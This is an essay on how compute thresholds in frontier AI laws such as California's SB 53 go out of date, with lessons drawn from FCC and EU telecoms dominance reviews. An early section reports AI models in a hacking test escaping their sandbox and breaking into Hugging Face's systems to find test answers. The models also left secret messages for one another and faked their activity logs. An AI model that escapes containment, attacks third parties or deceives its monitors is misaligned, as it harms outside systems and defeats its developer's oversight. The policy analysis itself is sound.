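# How to revise the thresholds for frontier AI obligations, with evidence from telecoms regulation

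## Frontier AI thresholds and why they go out of date

Frontier AI laws put special duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws, and members of Congress have circulated a federal draft. Lawmakers did not want to burden every company that trains a model, so they set a threshold, usually based on the amount of computing used in training, and applied the duties only to models or companies above it. A covered company typically has to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the government. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, while companies keep buying more of it, so a threshold that made sense in one year may make little sense three years later. Whoever revises it will need evidence held mostly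 by the companies with the most at stake.

### The Hugging Face breach and California's reporting rule

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The California Assembly's briefing paper for state legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the incident. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their ordinary safety restrictions reduced or disabled. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected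 it to its own testing.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", although the law seemed designed for such a case. He said the state knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose.

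Snow did not say which threshold was at issue. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan lists the possibilities: a "flat threshold" (almost certainly the transcriber's mishearing of "FLOP", the unit of the compute threshold), a "spend threshold" (presumably the law's revenue threshold), injury or death to 50 people, or a billion dollars. Snow picked none of them and said his office was still evaluating the thresholds. A spokesperson for the office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law does not aim to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident to the state. This is a statement of policy, and any legal reason would have to come from the statute.

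Under SB 53 the duty to report arises only if the incident pertains to a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and only if the incident fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that fix how the model behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
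- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. The definition requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results.
- The model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

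Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a loss near a billion dollars from the breach, so only the description about deception could still apply. This is odd, because the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's control. Both happened, but on too small a scale to meet the definition.

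The state's position is least secure on the deception clause, which requires no injury or minimum loss. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statutory wording is narrower. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission and published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified. Mission Local reported that METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds much like subverting the developer's monitoring. The clause also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement, and the state has not publicly explained how it made that judgement, or whether it made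 one. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told the hearing that he could not classify the incident legally until the company had finished its investigation.

Another possible explanation is that the models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. In that case, they were not legally frontier models, the four descriptions did not apply, and the statute only encouraged the company to report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, took this view in December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, he said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so it is unclear what he based this view on.

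The two gaps need separate fixes, because rewriting the four descriptions would still miss a model below the compute threshold, and cutting the threshold to a tenth would still leave an intrusion that injures nobody unreported. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for changes within weeks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols, and he convened experts to recommend updates. Their proposals, released with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), were state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order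 an emergency shutdown. The next governor and legislature will decide what to do with these recommendations.

Snow told the August hearing that SB 53 is "designed to evolve with technology rather than locking in static technical rules". But the 10^26 figure is written into the statute, and according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, the state's technology department can only advise the Legislature on redefining who is covered.

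### What the lines measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers use a very similar abbreviation for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, but the laws count the total. Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations and less than twelve days to reach 10^25.

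A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A capability threshold is based on what tests show a model can do, such as give expert-level help in making a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. Compute is attractive because it is a single number that a company can estimate before training begins. Capability is closer to what legislators worry about, but somebody has to design the tests, run them and decide what counts as a pass.

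A frontier developer is a company that trains models above the legal compute threshold. California calls the developer "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. A large one must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. In the framework, the company describes the capability thresholds it has set for itself. California's rules therefore already combine a compute threshold that determines which companies are covered with capability thresholds that large developers set themselves and use in managing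 catastrophic risk.

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing model. Without this rule, a company could stay below the threshold by leaving later training out of the total.

The other laws, except the European one, closely resemble SB 53. Michelle Lopes Maldonado compared them in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published in August 2026.

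| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | The model is presumed to pose "systemic risk"; the developer may rebut this by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models | Center for Data Innovation, 28 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | California Legislature, approved 29 September 2025 |
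| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | California's language, in place of an earlier $100 million floor on compute cost and an earlier clause on distilled models | Center for Data Innovation, 28 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Matches California's language | Center for Data Innovation, 28 August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft in the US House, not law) | 10^26 FLOP | Matches California's language | Center for Data Innovation, 28 August 2026 |

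*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that two more federal bills were on the way from members of the House: a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act.

Four of the five rows use the same threshold, 10^26, but it was not derived separately for each. The Biden administration first used it in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, and Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the definitions that followed. A shared threshold spares companies from working to several definitions at once. But if 10^26 is wrong, California, New York and Illinois have all made the same mistake, and Congress would be copying it. The European threshold is ten times lower, but a developer that reaches it can argue for an exemption.

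### Too many models above the line

The simplest way for a fixed threshold to go out of date is for models in general to grow past it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, about sixteen months after the executive order. Around the same time, the research group Epoch AI forecast roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is a little less than a doubling every year. Maldonado cites this forecast. If the forecast is right, a category meant for a handful of exceptional systems will consist mostly of unexceptional ones by 2030.

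A firm count of the models above the threshold in late 2026 would require training compute totals, which the big laboratories generally keep secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, so outside counts rely on estimates. Models may have crossed the threshold more slowly than a projection from early 2025 would suggest. Anthropic now says that most of the models it released in 2026 stayed under it. This is weak evidence about the industry because it comes from a single company, which also believes it trains more efficiently than the rest.

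Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax, because developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk must produce risk frameworks, audits and reports. This objection is weaker in California. Two hundred models would come from fewer than two hundred companies, because a large developer releases several models a year. A small developer that crosses 10^26 must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a risk framework, which is required only of companies above the revenue threshold. Her stronger objection seems to be that a regulator that receives paperwork on two hundred models has less attention for the five that matter.

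The revenue threshold is also a fixed number, and revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A new company with plenty of investment but almost no sales could train one of the most capable models in the world and owe only the light duties.

### Too few of the capable ones

Better methods cause the opposite error. Researchers find improved training recipes, cleaner data and more economical model designs, and a level of ability that once took 10^26 operations comes to take fewer. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor *r* each year. A model that needed *C* operations at the start can then be matched after *t* years with

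C / r^t

operations. With *C* = 10^26, *r* = 3 and *t* = 2, the result is 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25. Two years on, a developer can build the equal of a model that the law covered and be almost a factor of nine below the line. It owes nothing under a pure compute threshold, although the model can do everything its regulated predecessor could.

Threefold is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and the answer depends heavily on it.

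| Yearly fall in compute needed | Match for a 10^26 model after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

More than three years have passed since the 2023 executive order. At a threefold annual rate, the capabilities that 10^26 operations could have produced then would now require less than 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. At a twofold rate, they would still require slightly more than that threshold. A legislature that wants to set a review date thus needs a defensible estimate of *r*, which may change. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research into algorithms, even if training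 runs do not get much bigger.

Developers can also get below the threshold without any general advance in methods. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, which reproduces much of the large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Pruning, which removes the weights that contribute least, and quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, also produce cheaper versions of a capable model. California's counting rule probably covers some of these cases. A company that prunes its own frontier model has modified an existing model, so the original training run still counts toward the total. The wording is harder to apply to a new model trained from scratch on a larger model's outputs, especially when the larger model belongs to another company. New York's law expressly covered distilled models, which partly solved this problem, but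 the legislature removed the clause in March 2026 to match California's law.

A training compute total also leaves out the computing that happens after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user who pays for more of that work often gets a better answer. Much of the cost and some of the ability therefore arise each time somebody uses the model. The total is also the same however many copies of the model its owner runs. In the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board that they used to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack.

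Thresholds can also miss models that are used together. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that attackers now break an operation into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable models with downloadable weights, and then use a frontier model to combine the results and finish the attack. Some of the models involved could fall far below any legal threshold. Anthropic has a commercial reason to point this out, since it sells closed models that compete with downloadable ones, but the technique would be a problem regardless of who reported it.

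### Which way should the line move?

There is a case for raising a compute threshold as computing grows and for lowering it as training methods improve. Both arguments can be sound in the same year, and then no single number will work. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations may cover a weak model that was trained inefficiently and miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to watch only the few most advanced developers, it should rise with the industry, so that models drop out of coverage once they become ordinary. It should fall as methods improve if the aim is to watch every model that could help someone kill fifty people, because a model does not become harmless when a better one comes out. An older model may become less harmful if defenders have used the time to prepare, but compute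 does not measure that. The findings at the start of SB 53 include both aims. Legislators wanted to track the frontier and spare smaller companies behind it, but they also wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The EU leans toward the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

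Until December 2026, the case for lowering the threshold rested largely on calculations like those in the table above. McCandlish's statement of 4 December added a real example. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. He also said that outsiders had overestimated the company's compute. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He called compute an essential input to AI research, but wanted regulators to look as well at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

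If he is right, the threshold has already failed as critics predicted, because SB 53's definition of a frontier model excluded some of the world's most capable models in the law's first year. The duties that attach to each frontier model, including incident reporting, would not have applied to them.

But the statement is hard to use as evidence. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so nobody can tell which were below the line or by how much. "Most" is a count of models, so a company that releases several small models for every large one could say the same even if nearly all its large ones were above 10^26. He also didn't say whether the figures included reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, as California's rule requires, or whether they included the computation of any larger model used to produce training material for a smaller one. Either choice could move a model across the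 line. Anthropic also had reasons for the disclosure beyond informing the public. It was claiming to train more efficiently than its peers, and since June it had been asking legislators to lower the line for large developers to 10^25, a proposal that others dispute. McCandlish did acknowledge that the disclosure puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and that the lower line would probably bind it more than most other developers.

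The proposed cut in the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would help only temporarily, because a threefold yearly improvement would offset it in about two years.

Telecoms regulators have faced a similar problem since 1980. They decide which carriers are dominant and therefore owe extra duties, and they must revisit those decisions as technology and competition change, using data that the carriers hold. The lobbying, delays and lawsuits that followed provide more than forty years of evidence on how such reviews go wrong.

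## How telecoms regulators decide who is dominant

Telecoms regulators reserve their heaviest duties for carriers with market power. A carrier is a company that transmits calls or data for the public, and market power is the ability to keep prices above what competition would allow. US law calls a carrier with market power dominant. The European Union and the United Kingdom use the term significant market power, or SMP, and their regulators periodically review each market for it. The best-documented American case is AT&T, which spent fifteen years as a dominant carrier before the regulator released it from most of the extra duties. Europe started with a numerical threshold, much as AI laws have done, and dropped it within a few years.

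### How the FCC sorted the carriers

The Communications Act of 1934 applied one set of rules to every company that offered telephone or telegraph service to the public. This caused little trouble while AT&T carried nearly all long-distance calls. After MCI entered the market in 1969, the same rules also applied to newcomers that had no power over prices. In 1979 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telecoms, opened the Competitive Carrier proceeding to decide how much of this regulation the newcomers needed. In its first order, in 1980, it divided carriers into dominant and non-dominant according to their power to control prices.

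The FCC classified AT&T, the independent local telephone companies, Western Union and the satellite carriers as dominant. It classified specialised carriers as non-dominant, along with resellers, which lease capacity on other companies' lines and sell it on. The proceeding's second order, the FCC's *Policy and Rules Concerning Rates for Competitive Common Carrier Services* (1982), describes what the difference meant in practice.

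| Subject | Dominant carrier | Non-dominant carrier after the 1980 order |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff (the schedule of prices and terms that a carrier files with the FCC) | 90 days' notice of a change | 14 days' notice, and the FCC presumes the tariff lawful |
| Cost support | Extensive economic data to justify the prices | None required by the FCC's rules |
| New lines | Approval from the FCC in advance | Blanket approval in the 48 contiguous states, with a report every six months |
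| Ending a service | Approval from the FCC in advance | Allowed 30 days after notice to customers, if a reasonable substitute exists |

The FCC thought the full rules did harm when applied to companies without market power. A small carrier that must announce a price cut three months ahead cannot respond quickly to demand, and investors may put their money elsewhere. In 1982 the FCC went further and stopped requiring resellers to file tariffs, an early use of forbearance (a decision not to apply a statutory duty that the regulator finds unnecessary).

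Jamison, Berg and Jiang (2009), in *Analyzing Telecommunications Market Competition*, use the FCC's orders to trace how it decided which firms had market power. The FCC looked at the number and size of competing firms, the barriers to entry, the availability of reasonable substitutes, and control of "bottleneck facilities", meaning equipment that rivals cannot do without. AT&T had market power by every one of these measures in 1980. It controlled about 80% of the country's local telephone lines, through which nearly every long-distance call had to pass, and it had over 90% of the market for private lines. The satellite carriers were harder to classify. The FCC found them dominant in 1980, but by the following year it was proposing to reverse that decision.

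Just before AT&T's break-up in 1984, the FCC made the definition more exact. A carrier has market power if it can raise its prices and keep them above the competitive level without losing so many customers that the increase becomes unprofitable. Simple algebra shows how many is too many. Let *m* be the carrier's margin (price minus the cost of serving one more unit, as a fraction of the price), *s* the proposed price rise as a fraction of the price, and *L* the fraction of sales lost. The profit on each unit of former sales was *m*, and afterwards it is (*m* + *s*)(1 − *L*). The increase loses money when

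L > s / (m + s)

If a carrier with a 45% margin raises its price by 5% (both figures are invented for illustration), it breaks even when it loses 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%, of its business. If it would lose more than that, it has no market power. A regulator therefore has to know whether rivals have the capacity to serve those customers and whether the customers would switch.

### AT&T's release

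In 1984, AT&T settled a federal antitrust case by giving up its local telephone companies, which controlled the lines that rival long-distance carriers needed to reach customers. The FCC continued to classify AT&T as dominant in long distance for another eleven years, but loosened the rules in stages. In 1989 it replaced limits on AT&T's profits with a price cap, under which average prices could rise each year by no more than inflation minus a fixed offset. In 1991 it found most business services "substantially competitive". For these services, it removed the cap, stopped requiring cost data and cut the notice period for tariff changes to 14 days, without deciding whether AT&T still had market power.

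AT&T forced that decision by asking for non-dominant status on 22 September 1993. Just over two years later, on 12 October 1995, the FCC voted 5–0 in AT&T's favour, according to *FCC Frees AT&T from Rules Regarding Long-Distance Tolls* (1995), an Associated Press report in The Virginian-Pilot. The FCC issued the written order eleven days after the vote.

By then AT&T's share of long-distance revenue had fallen from about 90% in 1984 to 55.2% in 1994. Its share of minutes had fallen to 58.6%, from a starting point that the order also gave as about 90%. But a later FCC staff report put AT&T's share of interstate minutes at just over 80% in late 1984, which would make the decline in minutes less steep. AT&T's share of the industry's transmission capacity was lower still, at 40 to 45% according to Kaserman and Mayo's *Competition and Asymmetric Regulation in Long-Distance Telecommunications*.

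Opponents argued that a share of nearly 60% was enough for dominance. The FCC replied that market share alone is a poor indicator of market power, and relied mainly on evidence about rivals and customers:

- **Rivals' spare capacity.** MCI and Sprint could take over 15% of AT&T's 1993 switched traffic overnight at no extra capacity cost. Together with a third company, LDDS/WilTel, they could absorb almost a third of AT&T's switched capacity within 90 days. Within a year, the largest competitors could take almost two-thirds of the traffic for a combined investment of $660 million.
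- **Customers' readiness to switch.** As many as 20% of AT&T's residential customers, who brought in 19% of its annual revenue, changed company at least once a year. Business customers routinely asked several carriers for offers.
- **Equal access.** About 97% of customers could choose a rival as their usual long-distance company and reach it without dialling extra digits, which had not been possible before the break-up.

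The capacity evidence is strong if only AT&T raises its prices. In the worked example, rivals needed capacity for 10% of AT&T's business and had enough for 15% immediately. AT&T supplied both the capacity and the switching figures, but the FCC noted that nobody disputed the capacity estimates. The switching evidence is less direct, because customers who switch once a year for a sign-up offer would not necessarily leave over a 5% price increase.

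Neither kind of evidence helps much if the rivals raise their prices too. The regional Bell companies, which had belonged to AT&T until 1984 and wanted to sell long distance, said that AT&T, MCI and Sprint were raising basic rates in lockstep. AT&T answered that its average revenue per minute had fallen once discounts were counted. The FCC found the evidence on coordination contradictory. It also held that any coordination was a problem of the whole industry, as its *Petition for Rulemaking to Reclassify AT&T Corp. as Having Dominant Carrier Status* (1997) explains. The test was whether AT&T could control prices by itself, so three companies that followed one another's increases could all be found non-dominant while customers paid too much. The FCC suspected that its own rules had encouraged the practice, because AT&T's long notice period let competitors see a price rise coming.

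Economists disagreed about whether the carriers were colluding. Several studies from the mid-1990s found tacit collusion, in which firms drift toward a monopoly price without an agreement. Kaserman and Mayo argued that low barriers to entry, spare capacity and the large number of carriers made collusion unlikely. Jamison and colleagues rely heavily on Kaserman and Mayo's criticisms of the other studies. But AT&T had filed an earlier version of Kaserman and Mayo's article with the FCC in June 1995 to support its case, and some of the opposing studies similarly served the Bell companies' interests.

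The new status freed AT&T's domestic services from the price cap and from several annual reporting requirements, including those on finances, rate of return and traffic. The notice period for changing a residential price fell from 45 days to one. AT&T still had the basic duties of a common carrier, and the FCC kept collecting data on usage.

AT&T also accepted conditions that did not bind its competitors. It promised a 15% discount to low-income residential customers for three years, and a guaranteed rate for people who made few calls, starting at $3 a month for the first 20 minutes. It also promised five days' notice of larger increases in residential rates, and of any departure from charging the same rates across the country. AT&T could be fined or lose its licences if it broke these promises. The promises were aimed at the customers least covered by the evidence of competition. Between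 1991 and 1995, AT&T's lowest available rates had fallen by 15 to 28% for households with monthly bills over $10, but households that spent less had no such discount.

The FCC said that AT&T's promises had not decided the case. When Hawaii later asked the FCC to strengthen them, AT&T replied that the regulator could not modify voluntary commitments that had not been the basis for its ruling. The FCC refused Hawaii's request, but mainly because Congress had by then imposed uniform pricing on all long-distance carriers. On 31 December 1996, two consumer groups petitioned the FCC to classify AT&T as dominant again. The FCC refused in October 1997, saying it had found no new evidence that justified another examination.

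AT&T's international service stayed under the dominant-carrier rules a little longer. The FCC declared AT&T non-dominant for that service on 9 May 1996, in *Motion of AT&T Corp. to be Declared Non-Dominant for International Service* (1996). Commissioner James Quello said that keeping the dominant status would do nothing but burden AT&T unfairly.

All of these findings depended on how the FCC defined the market. It treated long distance across the United States as a single market with no relevant submarkets. In remote Alaska, however, an AT&T subsidiary called Alascom had a legally protected monopoly. A competitor, GCI, argued that a company with a monopoly could hardly be non-dominant. AT&T answered that the area produced less than 0.05% of the industry's revenue and gave it no power over the national market. The FCC agreed that the 1995 release covered Alascom, but it kept the subsidiary's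 duties for the connecting services in which earlier orders had found it dominant. The FCC could not have redefined the market in the AT&T case, because the definition came from a rulemaking and US procedure did not allow it to change a rule while deciding one company's petition. It revised the definition after it had ruled on AT&T's petition.

### Europe's 25% rule

Most EU countries opened their telecoms markets to full competition on 1 January 1998. A new operator's customers needed to call the former monopoly's customers, so the two networks had to connect, and the former monopoly had a strong incentive to make this expensive. The European Union's *Directive 97/33/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1997), usually called the Interconnection Directive, addressed this problem with a threshold. National regulators were to presume that a company had significant market power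 if it held more than 25% of a particular telecoms market in the area where it was authorised to operate.

This was a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats a company as covered unless there is reason to decide otherwise. The regulator could find that a company above 25% did not have SMP, or that one below 25% did. Either way it had to consider the company's influence over market conditions, its turnover relative to the market, its control of access to customers, its financial resources and its experience. In the year the FCC stopped classifying AT&T as dominant, the company had 55% of revenue, more than twice the share at which the European rule would have presumed SMP.

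A company with SMP had to meet all reasonable requests for access to its network and treat rivals as well as it treated its own services. It had to base its connection charges on costs and bore the burden of proving that it had done so. It also had to publish a standard offer and keep separate accounts for interconnection.

The European Union's *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), the Framework Directive, soon replaced that rule with a test equivalent to dominance in competition law. A company now has SMP if it is strong enough to act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. According to the directive's preamble, the old definition had worked in the first stages of market opening but did not suit "more complex and dynamic markets".

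De Streel (2003), in *The New Concept of 'Significant Market Power' in Electronic Communications*, describes a system that was rigid beyond its numerical threshold. The directives fixed in advance the areas to regulate, defined by technical characteristics: fixed telephony, mobile telephony, leased lines and interconnection. A regulator that found a firm had significant market power had to impose the full set of duties, whether or not they fitted the problem.

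Market share can mislead in both directions when the market is badly defined. Suppose a company owns the only leased lines on a few rural routes and has 5% of the national total. It is a monopolist to the businesses on those routes, but the presumption does not apply to it. Another company has 30% of a market in which two equal rivals hold the rest. It probably cannot raise prices alone, but the regulator must presume that it has SMP. The regulator could correct either mistake by departing from the 25% figure, but only for one company at a time.

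De Streel gives four reasons for replacing the 25% market share threshold with a test of dominance. Regulators could follow the economics of a market more closely, gain legal certainty from forty years of competition cases, reach more consistent results across Europe, and remove duties market by market as competition grew. The argument from legal certainty is the least convincing. Case law does help courts and lawyers, but a company can check its market share much more easily than it can predict a finding of dominance. Europe accepted a slower procedure that was easier to contest in return for a more direct measure of market power.

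### The steps of a European review

The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 later replaced the Framework Directive and kept its basic procedure.

1. **The Commission lists markets.** The European Commission publishes a recommendation naming the telecoms markets that may need regulation in advance, as opposed to punishment after an abuse. A market has to meet three criteria together. It has high and lasting barriers to entry, it is not moving toward effective competition within the period under review, and competition law alone would not deal adequately with the problem.
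2. **The national regulator defines its own markets.** It takes the list as a starting point and works out which services customers treat as substitutes, and over what area. A regulator can also examine a market that is not on the list if it can show that the three criteria are met.
3. **It looks for SMP.** The regulator asks whether one company, or several acting jointly, has a position equivalent to dominance. The analysis has to look ahead, since a company may be about to lose its advantage.
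4. **It chooses remedies.** If nobody has SMP, the regulator must withdraw any existing duties. If somebody does, it must impose appropriate ones. For wholesale markets, where operators sell to one another, the main choices run from transparency through non-discrimination, separate accounts and access for rivals to price control.
5. **It consults.** Interested parties comment on the draft, and the regulator sends it to the Commission and to the regulators of other countries.
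6. **The Commission responds.** It can comment, and it can veto a market definition that departs from its list or a finding that a company does or does not have SMP. Its influence over the choice of remedies is weaker.

The regulator then repeats the review, normally within five years. The parties can also appeal to a court or another independent body.

Market definition affects the outcome of this procedure more than its place on the list suggests. Regulators usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine a single company controlling a service and ask whether it could profitably make a small but lasting price increase. If too many customers would switch to a substitute, they add the substitute to the market and repeat the test. The test uses the same break-even calculation as before.

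In 2007, when the United Kingdom still applied EU rules, the British regulator Ofcom ran this test on mobile call termination. This is the last stage of a call, in which the network of the person called delivers it and charges the caller's network. According to Jamison and colleagues, Ofcom found that the caller's network could not bypass the network of the person called, that callers had no alternative good enough to hold the charge down, and that no new technology was about to provide one. It therefore treated each mobile network as a separate market with one supplier, whose share was 100% by definition.

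After finding a 100% share, Ofcom also checked whether a new competitor could enter, whether large buyers could bargain the charge down, and whether prices were above competitive levels. It concluded that every mobile network had SMP over calls to its own customers, and it imposed price controls until 1 April 2011. A network with a tenth of the country's mobile subscribers would have been well below the old 25% threshold for mobile telephony, but it would still have had SMP under the economic test, which was applied to the particular service that other operators had to pay for.

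De Streel had foreseen this kind of result. He pointed out that the new rules, which their drafters presented as deregulation, could extend telecoms regulation or even make it permanent. The old regime had mainly targeted former state monopolies for their inherited advantages, whereas the new one could reach any company with market power that competition law would struggle to control.

### The shrinking list

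In practice the list of markets became much shorter.

| Commission recommendation | Markets listed |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 18 |
| 2007 | 7 |
| 2014 | 4 |
| 2020 | 2 |

The first of these numbers exaggerates the decline. EU legislators had required the Commission's first list to include a fixed set of markets, and according to De Streel these were mostly the areas already under regulation, divided more finely. The Commission could fully apply the three-criteria test only from 2007. A market can also leave the list while its prices remain regulated. Call termination, the subject of Ofcom's review, left the list in 2020 as the EU moved to a single set of maximum charges for all member states.

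The two remaining markets are wholesale local access at a fixed location, which is the connection to a home or office, and wholesale dedicated capacity, which serves mainly businesses. Both depend on lines that are expensive to build twice. BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, reported in September that a significant number of member states still regulated the listed markets at least in part. It said the likely reason was that the last stretch of the network is hard to duplicate. The Commission was already consulting on another revision of the list.

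In January 2026 the Commission proposed a larger change, the Digital Networks Act. The 2018 Code is a directive, which each country must write into its own law. The new act would replace it with a regulation that applies directly, leaving less room for national variation. It would also have countries plan the retirement of their old copper networks, where many of the original findings of market power began. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree to the proposal, and until it takes effect national regulators still work under the Code.

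### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 25% rule and the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP have nearly the same legal form. Both use a number to presume something harder to establish, which is market power for the 25% rule and dangerous capability for the AI Act. Both also allow exceptions. California's 10^26 threshold allows none, so a developer cannot escape it by showing that its model is weak, and the state cannot extend it to a stronger model that used less compute.

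Telecoms regulators also had to define the market in which they measured a company's share. AT&T was non-dominant in the United States as a whole, even though it was a monopolist in remote Alaska. AI regulators must likewise decide which operations count toward a model's total training compute.

The harms from regulating too little are very different in telecoms and AI, however. If the FCC stopped regulating AT&T as dominant too soon, customers would pay too much until somebody corrected the mistake, and the evidence would appear in published rates. AI laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a regulator cannot wait for one before revising a threshold. Telecoms history is therefore useful for deciding how to run a review, but it offers little guidance on how cautious the threshold should be.

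Regulators also apply dominant status to a company in a particular market, and it lasts until a regulator removes it. AT&T kept the status as it introduced new services. A compute threshold applies separately to each model, so a developer can be above it with one release and below it with the next, which is easier than it is for a carrier to lose market power. California's revenue threshold is closer to the telecoms approach because it covers the developer as a whole.

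Most telecoms reviews are about whether to release a company from extra duties it already has. Cases about adding duties, such as Ofcom's decision on mobile termination and the consumer groups' 1996 request to the FCC, are less common. A company seeking release wants a decision because its duties continue while it waits, as AT&T's did for two years. Developers who would be covered by a lower compute threshold have the opposite incentive, because they have no new duties until the decision is made. If training methods improve quickly, a two-year wait could remove most of the benefit of lowering the threshold.

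## Choosing the measure and getting the data

A regulator revising a threshold must first choose what to measure. One option is a proxy, something easy to count that usually accompanies the real concern, such as market share in the EU's 25% rule. Companies can predict the result and a small staff can check it, but a proxy becomes less accurate as technology and business practice change. The other option is a full assessment of each case, like the FCC's two-year study of AT&T. This is more accurate but takes longer and gives companies more findings to dispute.

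Between 1999 and 2017 the FCC tried both methods on one market, the dedicated lines that American businesses lease from telephone companies. It used a proxy for thirteen years, suspended it, spent years collecting data for a full assessment, and then adopted another proxy.

### Counting equipment in exchanges

A special access line runs between two places without passing through the local telephone switch. Banks use these lines to connect their branches, and mobile companies to connect their masts. The established local telephone companies, known as incumbents, owned most of the lines. Rival carriers also leased lines from them, because building their own to every customer would have cost too much. The four largest incumbents earned about $16 billion from special access in 2005, according to *FCC Needs to Improve Its Ability to Monitor and Determine the Extent* (2006), a report by the Government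 Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

The FCC had capped these prices since 1991. In 1999 it decided to loosen or lift the caps where competition could take their place, and it wanted a test that needed no market study. The FCC's *Special Access for Price Cap Local Exchange Carriers* (2012), a later order that reviews the decision, explains the reasoning. A rival that installs equipment in an incumbent's exchange, the building where local lines meet, has spent money that it cannot recover, so it will probably stay and compete. The FCC therefore looked at how many exchanges in a metropolitan area contained a rival's equipment. An incumbent that passed one of these triggers gained more freedom over prices in the whole area:

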